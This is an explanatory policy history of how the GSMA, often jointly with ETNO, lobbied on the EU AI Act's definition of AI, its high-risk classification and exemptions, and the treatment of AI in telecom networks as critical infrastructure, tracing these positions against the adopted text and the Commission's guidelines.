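# The GSMA's positions on the EU AI Act, from the 2020 White Paper to adoption in 2024

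## The GSMA, the making of the AI Act and the documents that survive

The GSMA is the global trade association of mobile network operators. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. While EU lawmakers were drafting and negotiating it, the GSMA pressed them for a narrower definition of AI, a finer test of which systems count as "high-risk", and lighter duties that would fall mainly on the companies that build AI systems. It also wanted AI in telecom networks left off the high-risk list. It made most of these arguments jointly with ETNO, an association of Europe's main telecom operators, so identifying the GSMA's own position at each stage takes some care.

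### Whom the GSMA represents

In a January 2019 press release, the GSMA (2019) said its members included more than 750 operators and over 350 other companies, including handset makers, software firms, equipment suppliers and internet companies. Its Brussels office, GSMA Europe, represents more than 200 operators in Europe and the Commonwealth of Independent States, with 730 million subscribers. A supplier that builds AI into network equipment and an operator that buys the equipment may want different things from a law that divides duties between builders and users. The GSMA mostly took the operators' side on the AI Act.

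ETNO, since renamed Connect Europe, is separate from the GSMA. In *EU telcos welcome the European Commission approach to digital leadership* (2020), it described itself as the association of Europe's leading telecom companies. The two associations often write together. ETNO and GSMA (2022) took a joint position on the Data Act, an EU law on access to data, and Connect Europe and the GSMA (2025) were still publishing joint views on the AI Act more than a year after its adoption. But in 2019 each sent its own comments on the Commission's draft ethics guidelines for AI, and in June 2020 ETNO alone published a response to the Commission's first plans for a law, titled *European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

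Operators care about AI law because they already use a lot of AI. The GSMA's *Response to the Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) sorts these uses into two groups. In the network, AI helps to detect faults, predict maintenance needs, and plan and tune capacity. On the commercial side, it sets promotional prices and runs virtual assistants, such as Telefónica's Aura. The *ETNO-GSMA position paper on European Commission proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) adds cybersecurity, energy saving and sales to business customers.

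Operators get much of this AI from vendors. GSMA and ETNO (2023) told telecom regulators that operators often rely on AI that vendors have embedded in network hardware, and may not fully control it. A vendor can push an update before the operator has had a chance to test it, and the operator depends on the vendor's goodwill to learn how a model works. In other settings, the industry has described itself as a developer of AI. When the Commission published its final ethics guidelines in April 2019, the GSMA's head of Europe, Afke Schaart, said that telecom companies would "play the lead role in developing AI solutions". The same company can fit both descriptions if, for example, it buys its network software and builds its own chatbot. Under the AI Act, the difference determines whether the operator or its vendor has the heavier obligations.

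### The terms of the law

*Subject Roles in the EU AI Act*, a 2025 paper, identifies six main categories of actor in the law. Two of them, the provider and the deployer, recur throughout the dispute. Under Article 3, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a provider develops an AI system or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its professional activity; the Commission's 2021 proposal called this party the "user". The roles attach to a particular system, so one operator can be the deployer of a vendor's traffic-management tool and the provider of its own fraud detector. The roles can also change. In its *Policy Guide* to the Act, the GSMA warned its members that an organisation can become the provider of a system somebody else built, for example by putting its own brand on it or substantially modifying it.

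The Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for. It bans a few uses, leaves most AI alone and requires that people be told when they are dealing with certain systems, such as chatbots, that these are machines. High-risk systems must meet requirements for risk management, data governance, technical documentation, automatic record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider is responsible for most of these.

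There are two ways for a system to count as high-risk in the adopted text, which the Council of the EU (2024) published. One runs through product safety law and catches AI in goods such as machinery or medical devices, where EU rules already demand an outside check. The other runs through Annex III, a list of areas of use that includes employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The Annex III route is the one that worried operators. (The annex numbers can mislead anyone who reads the old papers beside the final law. In the 2021 proposal Annex I was a list of AI techniques and Annex II listed the product laws; in the adopted Act the product laws are in Annex I and the list of techniques is gone.)

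A delegated act lets the Commission amend parts of a law, typically an annex, without a new full legislative procedure, though Parliament or the Council can block it. The Commission can change Annex III this way, so operators have to allow for the chance that a use outside the list today will be on it in a few years. The GSMA and ETNO complained about that uncertainty from 2021 on.

### From White Paper to law

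The dates up to March 2024 come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024) and, for the first entry, the European Commission's consultation page for its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

- 19 February 2020: the Commission publishes its White Paper, a consultation document on regulating AI, and takes comments until 14 June.
- 21 April 2021: the Commission proposes the AI Act.
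- December 2022: the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, adopts its negotiating position.
- 14 June 2023: the European Parliament adopts its own.
- December 2023: the institutions reach a political deal in trilogue, the closed negotiation among Parliament, Council and Commission over the final text.
- 2024: Parliament approves the text on 13 March and the Council on 21 May. The Act appears in the Official Journal on 12 July.

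The last two dates come from Springlex's copy of the Regulation (2024). The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, but most of its duties were to apply later, in stages. Parliament and the Council have since amended it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which, among other changes, postponed the dates for high-risk systems.

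### Where the GSMA started in 2019

The GSMA's first detailed statement on AI rules came before the White Paper. In 2018 the Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which published draft ethics guidelines for comment at the end of that year. The GSMA's response is dated 21 January 2019 (GSMA, 2019).

The experts had written that "no legal vacuum currently exists", since European law already applied to AI. The GSMA endorsed this statement and asked them to bear it in mind in their next task, making recommendations on policy and investment. But in the same passage it proposed a footnote saying that lawmakers might have to develop the existing framework further, for instance on cybersecurity. It also wanted competition authorities to have the tools to deal with companies that abuse exclusive access to data and platforms.

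The GSMA was thinking mainly of one existing law, the GDPR, the EU's general data protection regulation. It saw most of the harms in the draft as privacy harms. It argued that the GDPR already governed any AI that processes personal data, and that a second set of rules in slightly different words would cause confusion. Its main example was consent. The experts had treated informed consent as the way to respect a person's autonomy, but consent is only one of the GDPR's six legal grounds for processing data. The GSMA conceded that some GDPR principles would need extending to deal with harm to groups, society or the environment.

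The argument that existing data protection law is enough does not cover some of the operators' own AI. The GSMA wrote in the same response that network uses such as fault detection often involve no personal data, in which case the GDPR does not apply. Its argument for light control of network AI was that these uses have little direct effect on anyone's rights.

That is the principle of proportionality, which the GSMA applies throughout its response. It argues that systems that recommend films, recognise speech or translate should face no ethical scrutiny beyond the GDPR, and that the duty to explain a decision should grow with the harm a wrong decision could do. It accepts human control and a stop button where a system significantly affects people, but not for AI deep inside a network. Its best example is beamforming, in which a 5G antenna steers its signal towards the user. The system has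 to act in fractions of a second, so no human could usefully step in.

The GSMA also asked the experts to judge case by case how the guidelines should apply, since a virtual assistant and a surveillance system raise different issues. It suggested that they also test their checklist on ordinary uses, such as customer service, because everybody already agreed that all four of their planned examples were risky.

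Two of the GSMA's remarks are less consistent with its later positions. It accepted that mandatory risk assessments could be useful for highly sensitive AI, as in healthcare. It also called the regulatory focus on operators of critical IT infrastructure "no longer sufficient", because serious problems could now arise elsewhere, for instance in fleets of connected self-driving cars. The GSMA was asking regulators to look at other companies as well as those like its members, which differs from the position it took once telecom networks were being considered for the high-risk list.

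The 2019 response is good evidence of how the GSMA thought about risk, but not of whether it wanted a law, because the response concerned voluntary guidelines and no bill existed. Three days after the date of the response, the association hosted a discussion in Brussels at which participants agreed that the Commission should use and develop existing legislation rather than introduce new measures. But the GSMA's summary, *A European Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, reports the views of unnamed guests under the Chatham House rule and does not set out a GSMA position. By November 2021 the GSMA and ETNO were welcoming the Commission's initiative to regulate and arguing about its scope.

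### The documents, and the gaps between them

| Date | Document | Author | Addressee | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 January 2019 | Response to the draft ethics guidelines | GSMA | The Commission's expert group | Available |
| June 2020 | Position paper on the White Paper | ETNO alone | European Commission | Available; no GSMA counterpart found |
| 8 November 2021 | Position paper on the proposed Act | ETNO and GSMA | EU lawmakers | Available |
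| 2022, going by the file name | Update of the 2021 paper | Presumably both | Presumably the same | Out of reach |
| February 2023 | Reply to a draft report on AI in telecoms | GSMA and ETNO | BEREC, the EU body of telecom regulators | Available |
| October 2024 | Policy guide to the adopted Act | GSMA | Mainly mobile operators | Available |

The first gap in the surviving documents is from 2020. Searches of the GSMA's site and the Commission's pages turn up no GSMA submission on the White Paper, though there may have been one. The Commission received more than 1,250 contributions, as Wahl (2020) reported in *Commission: Interim Report on Consultation of AI White Paper*, and released them as a bulk download that could still contain a GSMA reply.

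ETNO's 2020 paper does not fill the gap in the GSMA's record, even though the joint paper of 2021 repeats parts of it word for word, including the image of connectivity and AI as a "virtuous circle". ETNO wrote in 2020 that any biometric identification in public spaces should always count as high-risk, and that lawmakers should refrain from AI-specific rules on safety and liability. Nothing shows that the GSMA agreed at the time. ETNO's own position also changed. In 2020 it called the White Paper's two-step test, which first picked out high-risk sectors and then risky uses within them, "very sensible". A year later it joined the GSMA in preferring the Commission's new approach, which no longer started from sectors. Treating the 2020 paper as the GSMA's would therefore attribute to the GSMA a change of mind for which there is no evidence.

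The record is much better for the proposal itself. The joint paper of November 2021 goes through the bill article by article, from the definition of AI to fines, and lists a policy manager from each association as a contact. No separate GSMA entry appears on the Commission's feedback page for the proposal, so the joint paper is the fullest statement of what the GSMA wanted from the bill.

There was apparently a later version of the *GSMA-ETNO position paper* (2021), because the two associations' web page for it links to a file with "update_2022_final" in its name. The file is inaccessible, and searches turn up no other copy. Its date is uncertain, since the web address places it in a folder for May 2021 and the record of the page shows no change after 14 November 2021. An update from 2022 could matter because the Council worked out its position that year. The GSMA and ETNO may have rewritten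 their demands in response to the Council's drafts, or they may have made only minor corrections.

The associations' February 2023 reply was to a draft report on AI in the telecom sector by BEREC, the Body of European Regulators for Electronic Communications, which had no vote on the Act. They expressly left out their wider case on critical digital infrastructure, the entry in Annex III that can cover telecom networks. The reply is most useful as a description of how operators use AI.

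The public record then has a gap of more than a year and a half, covering Parliament's position, the trilogue and the final votes. In November 2023 the two associations congratulated policymakers on another law in their *GSMA ETNO Statement on the Data Act final text* (2023), and said which parts they liked and which they did not. No similar statement turns up for the AI Act deal a month later. If the GSMA gave negotiators its views in those months, it seems to have done so in meetings or unpublished papers.

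The GSMA published its policy guide after the Act became law. The guide is undated, but its folder on the GSMA's server suggests October 2024. In an accompanying blog post, the GSMA said the guide covers the parts of the Act most relevant to mobile operators and the lessons of its own lobbying. In the guide, the GSMA reports that it and its European members were "actively engaged" in the negotiations, and it still asks the EU to exclude uses specific to mobile operators from the high-risk category. Its advice for future campaigns includes bringing in technical experts and having examples ready to share. The guide does not name any meetings, amendments or lawmakers.

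## What counts as AI, and which uses count as high-risk

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on software that meets its definition of an AI system and is used in a way that counts as high-risk. The GSMA tried to narrow both criteria, starting with the definition.

### Defining AI

EU law had no definition of AI in January 2019, so the GSMA told the Commission's expert group what the definition should contain. The GSMA wanted it to exclude software built on "traditional and determined algorithms", roughly meaning programs whose every step a person has set in advance. It should cover algorithms that make decisions by combining automation and feedback loops with advanced techniques such as machine learning, in which software works out its own rules from data. The GSMA also wanted the definition to include its principle of proportionality.

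The exclusion is easy to apply to a billing program that adds up minutes. It is harder to apply to a statistical forecast, where a person chooses the formula but the numbers in it come from the data. The GSMA's wording is also a little circular, since it describes the algorithms to be excluded as those "clearly not based on AI".

The Commission's White Paper of February 2020 described AI as technologies that "combine data, algorithms and computing power". ETNO, writing without the GSMA, objected that this could apply to any software. It asked the Commission to start from the expert group's definition, under which an AI system pursues a complex goal by gathering data about its environment, interpreting that data and choosing the best action.

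BEUC (2020), the European consumer organisation, also complained that month that the definition could cover almost any software ever written, and it recommended the same replacement as the telecom industry. But BEUC feared that companies would exploit a vague definition to argue that their products were not AI, and it wanted the law to cover algorithmic decision-making at every level of risk. Because groups that wanted a narrow law and groups that wanted a broad one asked for the same change, it is hard to credit any one of them with what followed.

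### The fight over Annex I

In April 2021 the Commission proposed a list. Under its Article 3(1), which a compilation of Hungarian, Irish and French comments on the bill, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), reproduces, AI was software that met two conditions. Its developers had used at least one technique from Annex I, and it could produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans had set. Annex I had three entries:

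- machine learning, including deep learning;
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems;
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

In their joint paper of November 2021, ETNO and GSMA objected to the last entry in the annex, which covered statistical methods and Bayesian estimation. Bayesian estimation starts from a prior estimate and revises it as data come in. Both are used in machine learning, but also in normal data processing. The annex already covered their use in machine learning, so naming them separately risked classifying ordinary software as AI. For example, an operator might use a spreadsheet to predict next month's traffic at a mast by fitting a straight line to last year's figures. This forecast would arguably have met the definition, because the method is statistical, a person set the objective and the output is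 a prediction.

The associations added that the GDPR might already regulate such methods, though it would rarely apply to impersonal data such as traffic totals for a mast.

As a fallback, they proposed that if lawmakers insisted on naming Bayesian and statistical methods, these should count as AI only when used to extract decisions from data automatically. This resembles the GSMA's 2019 definition, which also depended on automated decisions. The fallback would have excluded the traffic forecast, but it might also have excluded more troubling software. For example, a bank can use a statistical formula to score loan applicants and leave the decision to a clerk. Because the formula only produces a prediction, the system might have fallen outside the law even if the clerk did little more than read off the score.

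They also objected to the Commission's power to amend Annex I by delegated act. They argued that companies could not know which techniques the law covered if the Commission could keep adding to the list. They asked that changes be proportionate, follow regular and formal exchanges with industry, appear in advance in a public rolling plan and go through public consultation, but they did not ask lawmakers to remove the power. In the same passage they accepted that the law had to be flexible enough for future applications.

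### The adopted definition

The final Article 3(1) has no list of techniques. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment and infers from its input how to produce a result, which can be a prediction, a recommendation, a decision or a piece of content (quoted in European Commission, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, 2025).

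This definition separates AI from other software by its ability to infer. Recital 12, in the Act's preamble, lists two kinds of technique that make inference possible: machine learning, and approaches that reason from knowledge people have encoded. It excludes "simpler traditional software systems" and systems that run on rules defined solely by people. This is close to what the GSMA had asked for in 2019. The recital also does not mention statistical approaches or Bayesian estimation, and because Annex I was removed, the Commission has no list of techniques to extend by delegated act.

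The boundary is still uncertain, and the Commission's guidelines on it bind nobody. The European Commission approved them in draft on 6 February 2025 and adopted them on 29 July. They place several kinds of software outside the definition:

- basic data processing, such as a database search for everyone who bought a product last month;
- software that only describes data, such as a sales dashboard;
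- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches through moves by fixed rules;
- simple predictors, such as one that estimates a customer's waiting time from the past average.

Operators gain most from another exclusion, which covers systems that speed up or approximate well-established optimisation methods. The Commission gives the example of machine-learning models that predict network traffic and allocate power and bandwidth in satellite communications. These models can fall outside the definition if they perform about as well as established methods and only make the system run more efficiently. By the same reasoning, some of the software that operators use to tune their networks might not count as AI.

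But the European Commission also treats machine-learning systems that forecast energy use from smart meters, weather and consumer behaviour as AI, because they find complex correlations that simpler methods miss. A system that forecasts mobile traffic could resemble either example. Whether it is AI seems to depend on how far it outperforms older methods. That is an odd test for a legal definition, because an engineer could bring a product under the law by improving it.

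The guidelines are also unclear about regression, the family of methods behind many credit and risk scores. The Commission mentions linear and logistic regression in its passage on optimisation, but it is hard to tell whether it means to exclude regression models themselves or only software that accelerates them. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties criticised the draft as unclear in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025).

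The definition of AI matters less to most companies than these disputes suggest, because the Act places few or no obligations on most AI. A company's obligations depend much more on whether its use of AI counts as high-risk.

### From risky sectors to risky uses

The White Paper generally classed an AI application as high-risk only if it was used in a sector where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare, transport or energy, and the particular use was also risky. Hospital appointment-scheduling software would normally not qualify, despite being used in healthcare, because a fault in it would rarely do serious harm. The Commission would always treat AI used for recruitment or remote biometric identification as high-risk.

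The 2021 proposal dropped the sectors and classed any system intended for a use listed in Annex III as high-risk. ETNO and GSMA preferred this because it was more targeted, gave more legal certainty, and let companies develop good practice in narrow domains. They also praised the Commission for listing the uses clearly, so that providers and users would know their obligations.

The associations still called the approach "static" because it presumed that everything in a listed use was high-risk, whereas the actual risk often depends on what a system does and in what setting. Article 7(2) of the bill required the Commission to weigh the likely harm to health, safety and fundamental rights before it added a use to Annex III. The associations wanted the same criteria to determine whether a specific application within a listed area was high-risk, so that harmless systems could be excluded.

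This request would have restored the White Paper's judgment on each use, which the proposal had dropped. Under the old use condition, the hospital's scheduling software would not have counted as high-risk. The associations still welcomed the removal of the sector condition.

The associations complained that the list was static and, in the same paper, that the Commission could change it too easily by delegated act. These complaints are compatible, because a list can be too rigid for an individual product today and still change unpredictably over several years. The harder problem is that a test of context removes some of the certainty the associations had just praised. A company can look up a use in a list, but it has to argue about context, and a regulator may disagree.

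### The three parameters

The associations suggested three parameters for judging whether a context or use was high-risk.

The decision parameter concerns the consequences of the system's output. The example given was software that assigns customer inquiries to service agents. It acts autonomously, but nobody's safety or rights are at stake.

The methods parameter concerns how the system works. They wrote that self-learning systems and machine learning could pose a greater risk than systems based on predictive statistics.

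The transparency parameter concerns how much of the system's workings people can see. The less they can see, the harder the system is to monitor or control, and the higher the risk.

They offered no thresholds or weights, and they did not explain who would apply the parameters or what should happen when they conflict.

The decision parameter fits the rest of the argument. The customer service example supports it only weakly, because Annex III did not list such software. A better comparison is with software that classifies emergency calls, which the adopted annex lists. That software may do technically similar work, but a mistake can kill someone.

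The methods parameter fits badly with the opening of the same paper, which praises the Commission for regulating the use of AI and its effects on society "rather than the technology itself". The parameter would make the technology part of the test. A reasonable argument for it is that a system that keeps learning may behave in ways that nobody checked before its release. But under this parameter, two companies doing the same thing to the same people could face different law because of an engineering choice, even though a rejected job applicant is no better off if the employer used a simple statistical model.

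The transparency parameter has some of the same difficulty, and it could have hurt operators. In 2019 the GSMA warned that requiring absolute transparency would rule out deep learning, and it doubted that anyone could practically explain the logic of complex systems. An operator that buys an opaque system from a vendor would have scored worse on transparency than one using its own simple model.

### Two recruitment chatbots

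The associations' best example compared two chatbots in a personnel department, one that only gives information to potential applicants and one that makes recruitment decisions by itself. The associations argued that the law had to treat the two differently and that the 2021 text could not.

The bot that made decisions was clearly high-risk under that text, since Annex III covered AI for recruiting and selecting people. It is less clear whether the bot that gave information was high-risk, because that depends on whether answering questions about a vacancy counts as recruitment. The associations assumed that it would be covered. Their fear was reasonable, because the bill gave companies no exemption if a regulator read the entry broadly.

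Two of the three parameters can give the wrong answer on the associations' own example. Suppose the informing bot runs on a large language model and the deciding bot is a questionnaire with a simple statistical score. The decision parameter gives the intended answer. But the language model uses machine learning and is hard to inspect, so the methods and transparency parameters make the harmless informing bot look riskier.

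The adopted law handles it through exemptions. Under the final text, which the European Commission's *Article 6* page reproduces, a system in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. Article 6(3) applies this to a system that does any one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories;
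- improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as polishing a finished text;
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepares for an assessment, for instance by indexing or searching files.

The scope of these exemptions depends on the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reported that the final version was due by the end of the year, but searches turn up only the draft.

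The draft has no example of a bot that answers applicants' questions, but it does cover similar software. The European Commission exempts software that schedules interviews, sends reminders and records requests for a sign-language interpreter, because it plays no part in selecting candidates. It also exempts software that sends personalised emails to acknowledge applications. A bot that gives every applicant the same facts seems no more influential than these, so it is probably exempt, if the list of high-risk uses covers it at all.

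A chatbot that assesses job applicants remains high-risk. The Commission's examples include a system that scores applicants' written or spoken answers and ranks the applicants for interview, and that might talk to them through an avatar. Having a person approve the ranking would not change the classification.

Many real chatbots will fall between the two, and for them the rule on profiling matters most. A system in Annex III that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, reliability or interests. Drawing conclusions about people's suitability is profiling, though merely sorting them by age or height may not be. If the employer upgrades the informing bot to ask about applicants' experience and steer each of them towards the vacancy that suits them best, the bot is evaluating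 people as part of recruitment, and the exemptions no longer apply.

Whether a tool is high-risk also depends on who controls it. The Commission leaves software that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker off the high-risk list if the jobseeker runs it and only the jobseeker sees the results. A company cannot keep a chatbot that only gives information off the list by splitting a larger product into modules. If one module chats, another scores, and their joint output materially influences who gets an interview, the Commission treats them as a single high-risk system.

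The adopted law probably gives the associations the result they wanted for their example, because it considers a system's influence on decisions, which is close to their decision parameter. The four conditions don't cover methods or transparency. The test also includes the "notion of harm" that the associations wanted, but the Commission reads it narrowly. In its draft, the four conditions are exhaustive and there is no separate assessment of whether a system is risky. A company whose listed system is harmless for a reason outside those conditions would still have to treat it as high-risk.

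### Who decides that a system is exempt

The provider decides whether a system listed in Annex III is exempt from the high-risk category, and this drew the strongest criticism. During the negotiations, the Council and Parliament had each proposed an exemption. The Council would have excused systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament would have counted a listed system as high-risk only if it posed a "significant risk". A developer who thought its system posed no such risk would have had to notify a national authority, which would have had three months to respond.

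In a July 2023 statement in Statewatch's *EU civil society calls for rights to be prioritised*, civil-society groups warned that such a step would amount to self-regulation and encourage larger companies to under-classify their systems. On 7 September BEUC published a second statement, *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023), with 118 signatories, including Amnesty International. The signatories objected that companies subject to the law would decide whether it applied to them. They expected member states to interpret "high-risk" differently, authorities to lack the resources to check companies' assessments, and unscrupulous developers to gain an advantage over responsible ones. They asked lawmakers to restore the Commission's original rule, which the GSMA and ETNO had called static.

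Both sides appealed to legal certainty. The associations argued that a fixed list left companies unsure whether harmless products were covered, while the signatories argued that exemptions would leave everybody unsure which products were covered. The signatories blamed "Big Tech and other industry players" for the change but did not name the GSMA or any other lobby.

Lawmakers kept self-assessment but limited it. The four conditions are more specific than either institution's version, and the profiling rule makes many of the systems the signatories feared most, such as those that evaluate jobseekers, ineligible for the exemption. Under the European Commission's text of Article 6, a provider that claims an exemption must document its reasoning before it puts the system on the market, register the system and hand over the assessment if an authority asks. Authorities can re-examine the classification,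 order corrections and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk rules.

These safeguards address part of the criticism. Registration in an EU database gives authorities and customers a list of systems that providers have judged not to be high-risk, which makes suspicious claims easier to find. But the Act omits Parliament's three-month review, so a provider can document its view, register and start selling, and an authority that disagrees has to challenge it afterwards. The signatories' concern about resources therefore remains largely unaddressed. It will also remain untested for some time, because the Annex III rules now apply only from 2 December 2027, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

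The associations did not get the stability they wanted either. The Commission can still change Annex III by delegated act, and Article 6 lets it change the exemptions in a similar way. It may add or modify conditions if there is concrete and reliable evidence that listed systems are harmless, and it must delete a condition if such evidence shows that the deletion is needed to maintain the level of protection. No amendment may lower the overall level of protection. An operator could therefore lose an exemption it relies on even if neither its product nor the list of uses changes.

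## Whether AI in telecom networks is high-risk

Operators use some AI that any employer might use, such as recruitment software, and the same high-risk rules apply to them as to other employers. The dispute specific to telecoms was about the AI that runs and maintains the network.

### What AI does in a network

The GSMA's *The Mobile Industry and AI*, a guide for policymakers, gives examples of how operators use AI in their networks. AT&T predicts outages from patterns in its network records and in more than 1.2 trillion alarms and alerts a day. KT, in South Korea, has a system that finds the cause and location of a network failure within a minute. Telenor forecasts the load on each of the thousands of radio units in a network and puts radios into a low-power "sleep mode" where it expects little demand. Deutsche Telekom looks for fraudulent traffic and stops it in near real time. Other systems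 predict when a component will wear out, so engineers can replace it before it fails.

In 2019 the GSMA considered that technical uses like these barely affect individual rights. That seems right for most of them, since putting a radio into sleep mode at night involves no judgment about anyone. Fraud detection is a partial exception because it can block a legitimate customer. But the high-risk rules also protect health and safety, and a network failure can endanger people even if no system has made a decision about them.

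ETNO raised a similar problem in 2020, because the White Paper treated healthcare as a risky sector. It asked whether an operator that sold hospitals "smart connectivity", a connection whose quality AI helps to guarantee, would count as working in that sector and need official approval before selling it. ETNO wanted the law to count only harm that the AI system itself could directly cause. Otherwise, it argued, the same component could be high-risk or not depending on where a customer installed it.

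If AI in the network causes a connection to drop while a hospital doctor is monitoring a patient remotely, the patient may be hurt as badly as if the AI had injured them directly. ETNO's proposed test of directness would ignore that harm, however severe.

### How digital networks got onto the list

The Commission's 2021 proposal left digital networks out of its entry on critical infrastructure, so operators did not face the question of whether AI in their networks was high-risk. The later versions added digital networks.

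| Date | Text | AI systems covered by the infrastructure entry |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | Safety components in road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity |
| 29 November 2021 | Council presidency draft | The same, plus systems that control digital infrastructure or are safety components of it |
| December 2022 | Council position | Safety components only, now including those in critical digital infrastructure |
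| June 2023 | Parliament position | Safety components, including those in critical digital infrastructure |
| 2024 | Adopted Act | Safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity |

ETNO and GSMA dated their joint paper 8 November 2021, when the draft Act had no entry on digital networks for them to object to. Three weeks later Slovenia, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, circulated a draft that added one, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). The presidency had asked governments for written comments in October, and 18 replied. It said it had worked from those comments and from discussions in the Council, but in its summary of the changes it gave no reason for adding digital infrastructure and did not name the government that had asked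 for it.

The Slovenian wording covered any AI system intended to "control" digital infrastructure, whether or not the system was related to safety. Telenor's sleep mode would arguably have been high-risk under that draft, simply because it switches parts of a network on and off.

Over the next year the Council narrowed the entry. A draft of 11 November 2022 listed *critical* digital infrastructure. *ETSI Activities in the field of Artificial Intelligence* (Mueck, Forbes and colleagues, 2023) described this change as likely to be approved. (ETSI is a European standards body, and several of the paper's writers worked for network suppliers such as Ericsson and Huawei.) Allen & Overy's *The Council of the EU adopts an approach* confirms that the Council's final position kept the entry. According to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional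 negotiations*, only safety components that guarantee the integrity of critical infrastructure would be high-risk. For operators, dropping "control" probably mattered more than adding "critical", since most AI in a network controls something and very little of it is for safety.

The GSMA's earliest available comment on the entry is from February 2023, after the Council had already narrowed it.

### The reply to the telecom regulators

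In their reply to BEREC, whose draft report had described six uses of AI in the sector, GSMA and ETNO called the uses well chosen and "fundamentally low risk". They wrote that operators were not using AI to make or influence decisions in ways likely to infringe people's fundamental rights or undermine their safety, and that most of the uses just made the network perform better. The associations thought that CE marking, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU rules, was enough to deal with the limited risks, and that further certification was unnecessary.

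They also argued for restraint on the grounds that telecom law, especially its rules on network security and integrity, already covered these tools, and that the AI Act would apply as well. They added that people "very often" supervised the processes in which operators used AI.

The associations also resisted most of BEREC's specific suggestions. BEREC had worried that operators have less data from the countryside than from cities, so that AI might serve rural areas worse, and had suggested making operators disclose the weights and trade-offs in their algorithms. The associations doubted that disclosure would work, because each tool is so specific. They were equally doubtful about sharing data and models with municipalities or rival operators, since a tool works only in the environment it was trained for. They also saw no need for rules on the resources that AI consumes, because an operator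 has no economic reason to run an inefficient tool.

BEREC had noted that lawmakers were debating the entry on critical digital infrastructure but had left the issue out of its report. The associations therefore said only that the report would help to show why AI systems in such infrastructure should not "as a rule" be high-risk.

The argument about existing law is weaker than it looks. The associations cited the coming AI Act as a reason for telecom regulators to hold back, but also asked to keep the same systems out of the high-risk category, where the Act imposes most of its duties. If both requests had succeeded, network AI would have been subject to the existing telecom rules and little else. Human supervision is also an uneven safeguard. The claim that it happens "very often" allows for exceptions, and beamforming, an example the GSMA itself gave in 2019, happens too fast for anyone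 to supervise.

The claim about low risk is stronger, but it covers only how these systems affect customers when they work. Lawmakers were worried that a failure in such infrastructure could endanger life and health on a large scale and seriously disrupt social and economic life, a reason given in recital 55 and summarised by the European Commission. For example, an AI system that pushed a bad configuration to every switch in a region could leave everyone there unable to call an ambulance for several hours, even though it had not profiled or judged anyone.

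### The adopted rule

The adopted Act only partly addresses this concern. Point 2 of Annex III covers AI systems intended to be used as safety components in the management or operation of listed kinds of critical infrastructure.

Recital 55, quoted in *Connect Europe and the GSMA views on the Digital Omnibus* (2025), describes a safety component as a system that directly protects the physical integrity of critical infrastructure, or the health and safety of people and property, but is "not necessary in order for the system to function". The failure of such a component might directly put the infrastructure at physical risk, and therefore people and property.

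Under the condition about necessity, an AI system that a network cannot run without is harder to classify as a safety component, even though its failure would do the most damage. The rule is meant for smoke detectors and pressure gauges, and it probably would not cover the bad configuration in the example above.

In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission reads the recital narrowly. A system has to perform a protective function itself, for example by detecting a physical danger, preventing or limiting harm, or supervising another safety system. The entry does not cover systems that only optimise cost or performance, or systems that carry traffic without controlling its content or destination. The Commission also focuses on the physical integrity of the infrastructure, whereas the recital mentions the health and safety of people as an alternative. A court that treated health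 and safety as a separate ground could find more systems to be high-risk.

Recital 55 also excludes systems used solely for cybersecurity from the category of safety components. The Commission's examples include software that detects unauthorised access and a "honeypot", a decoy that lures attackers so that defenders can identify and neutralise them. Much of the operators' network-security AI therefore falls outside the entry, even though a cyberattack could cause the kind of disruption that lawmakers had in mind.

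The Act takes its meaning of "critical" from Directive (EU) 2022/2557, under which member states identify the organisations that provide essential services. These services include public telecom networks, data centres, cloud computing and internet exchange points. The European Commission concludes that a system is high-risk under this entry only if its intended user is an organisation that a member state has identified as critical. The law firm McCann FitzGerald points out in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* that the same system is outside the entry when any other organisation deploys it.

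ETNO had complained in 2020 that a component's status would depend on where it was installed. Under this reading, it depends on whether a government has identified the operator installing it as critical. This spares smaller operators that have not been identified, but a vendor may not know which of its customers have been identified. The Commission answers that the vendor can build to the high-risk standard anyway, or the customer can demand this in its contract without explaining why.

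### Applying it to an antenna and a data centre

A system like Telenor's, which lowers an antenna's power to save electricity, is not a safety component because it protects nothing. This is so even if the operator is a critical entity, which would make its network critical digital infrastructure. The classification is an inference from the rule, since the Commission's examples do not cover antenna power. The Commission indirectly supports this conclusion by placing AI that optimises a network or predicts its load outside the entry.

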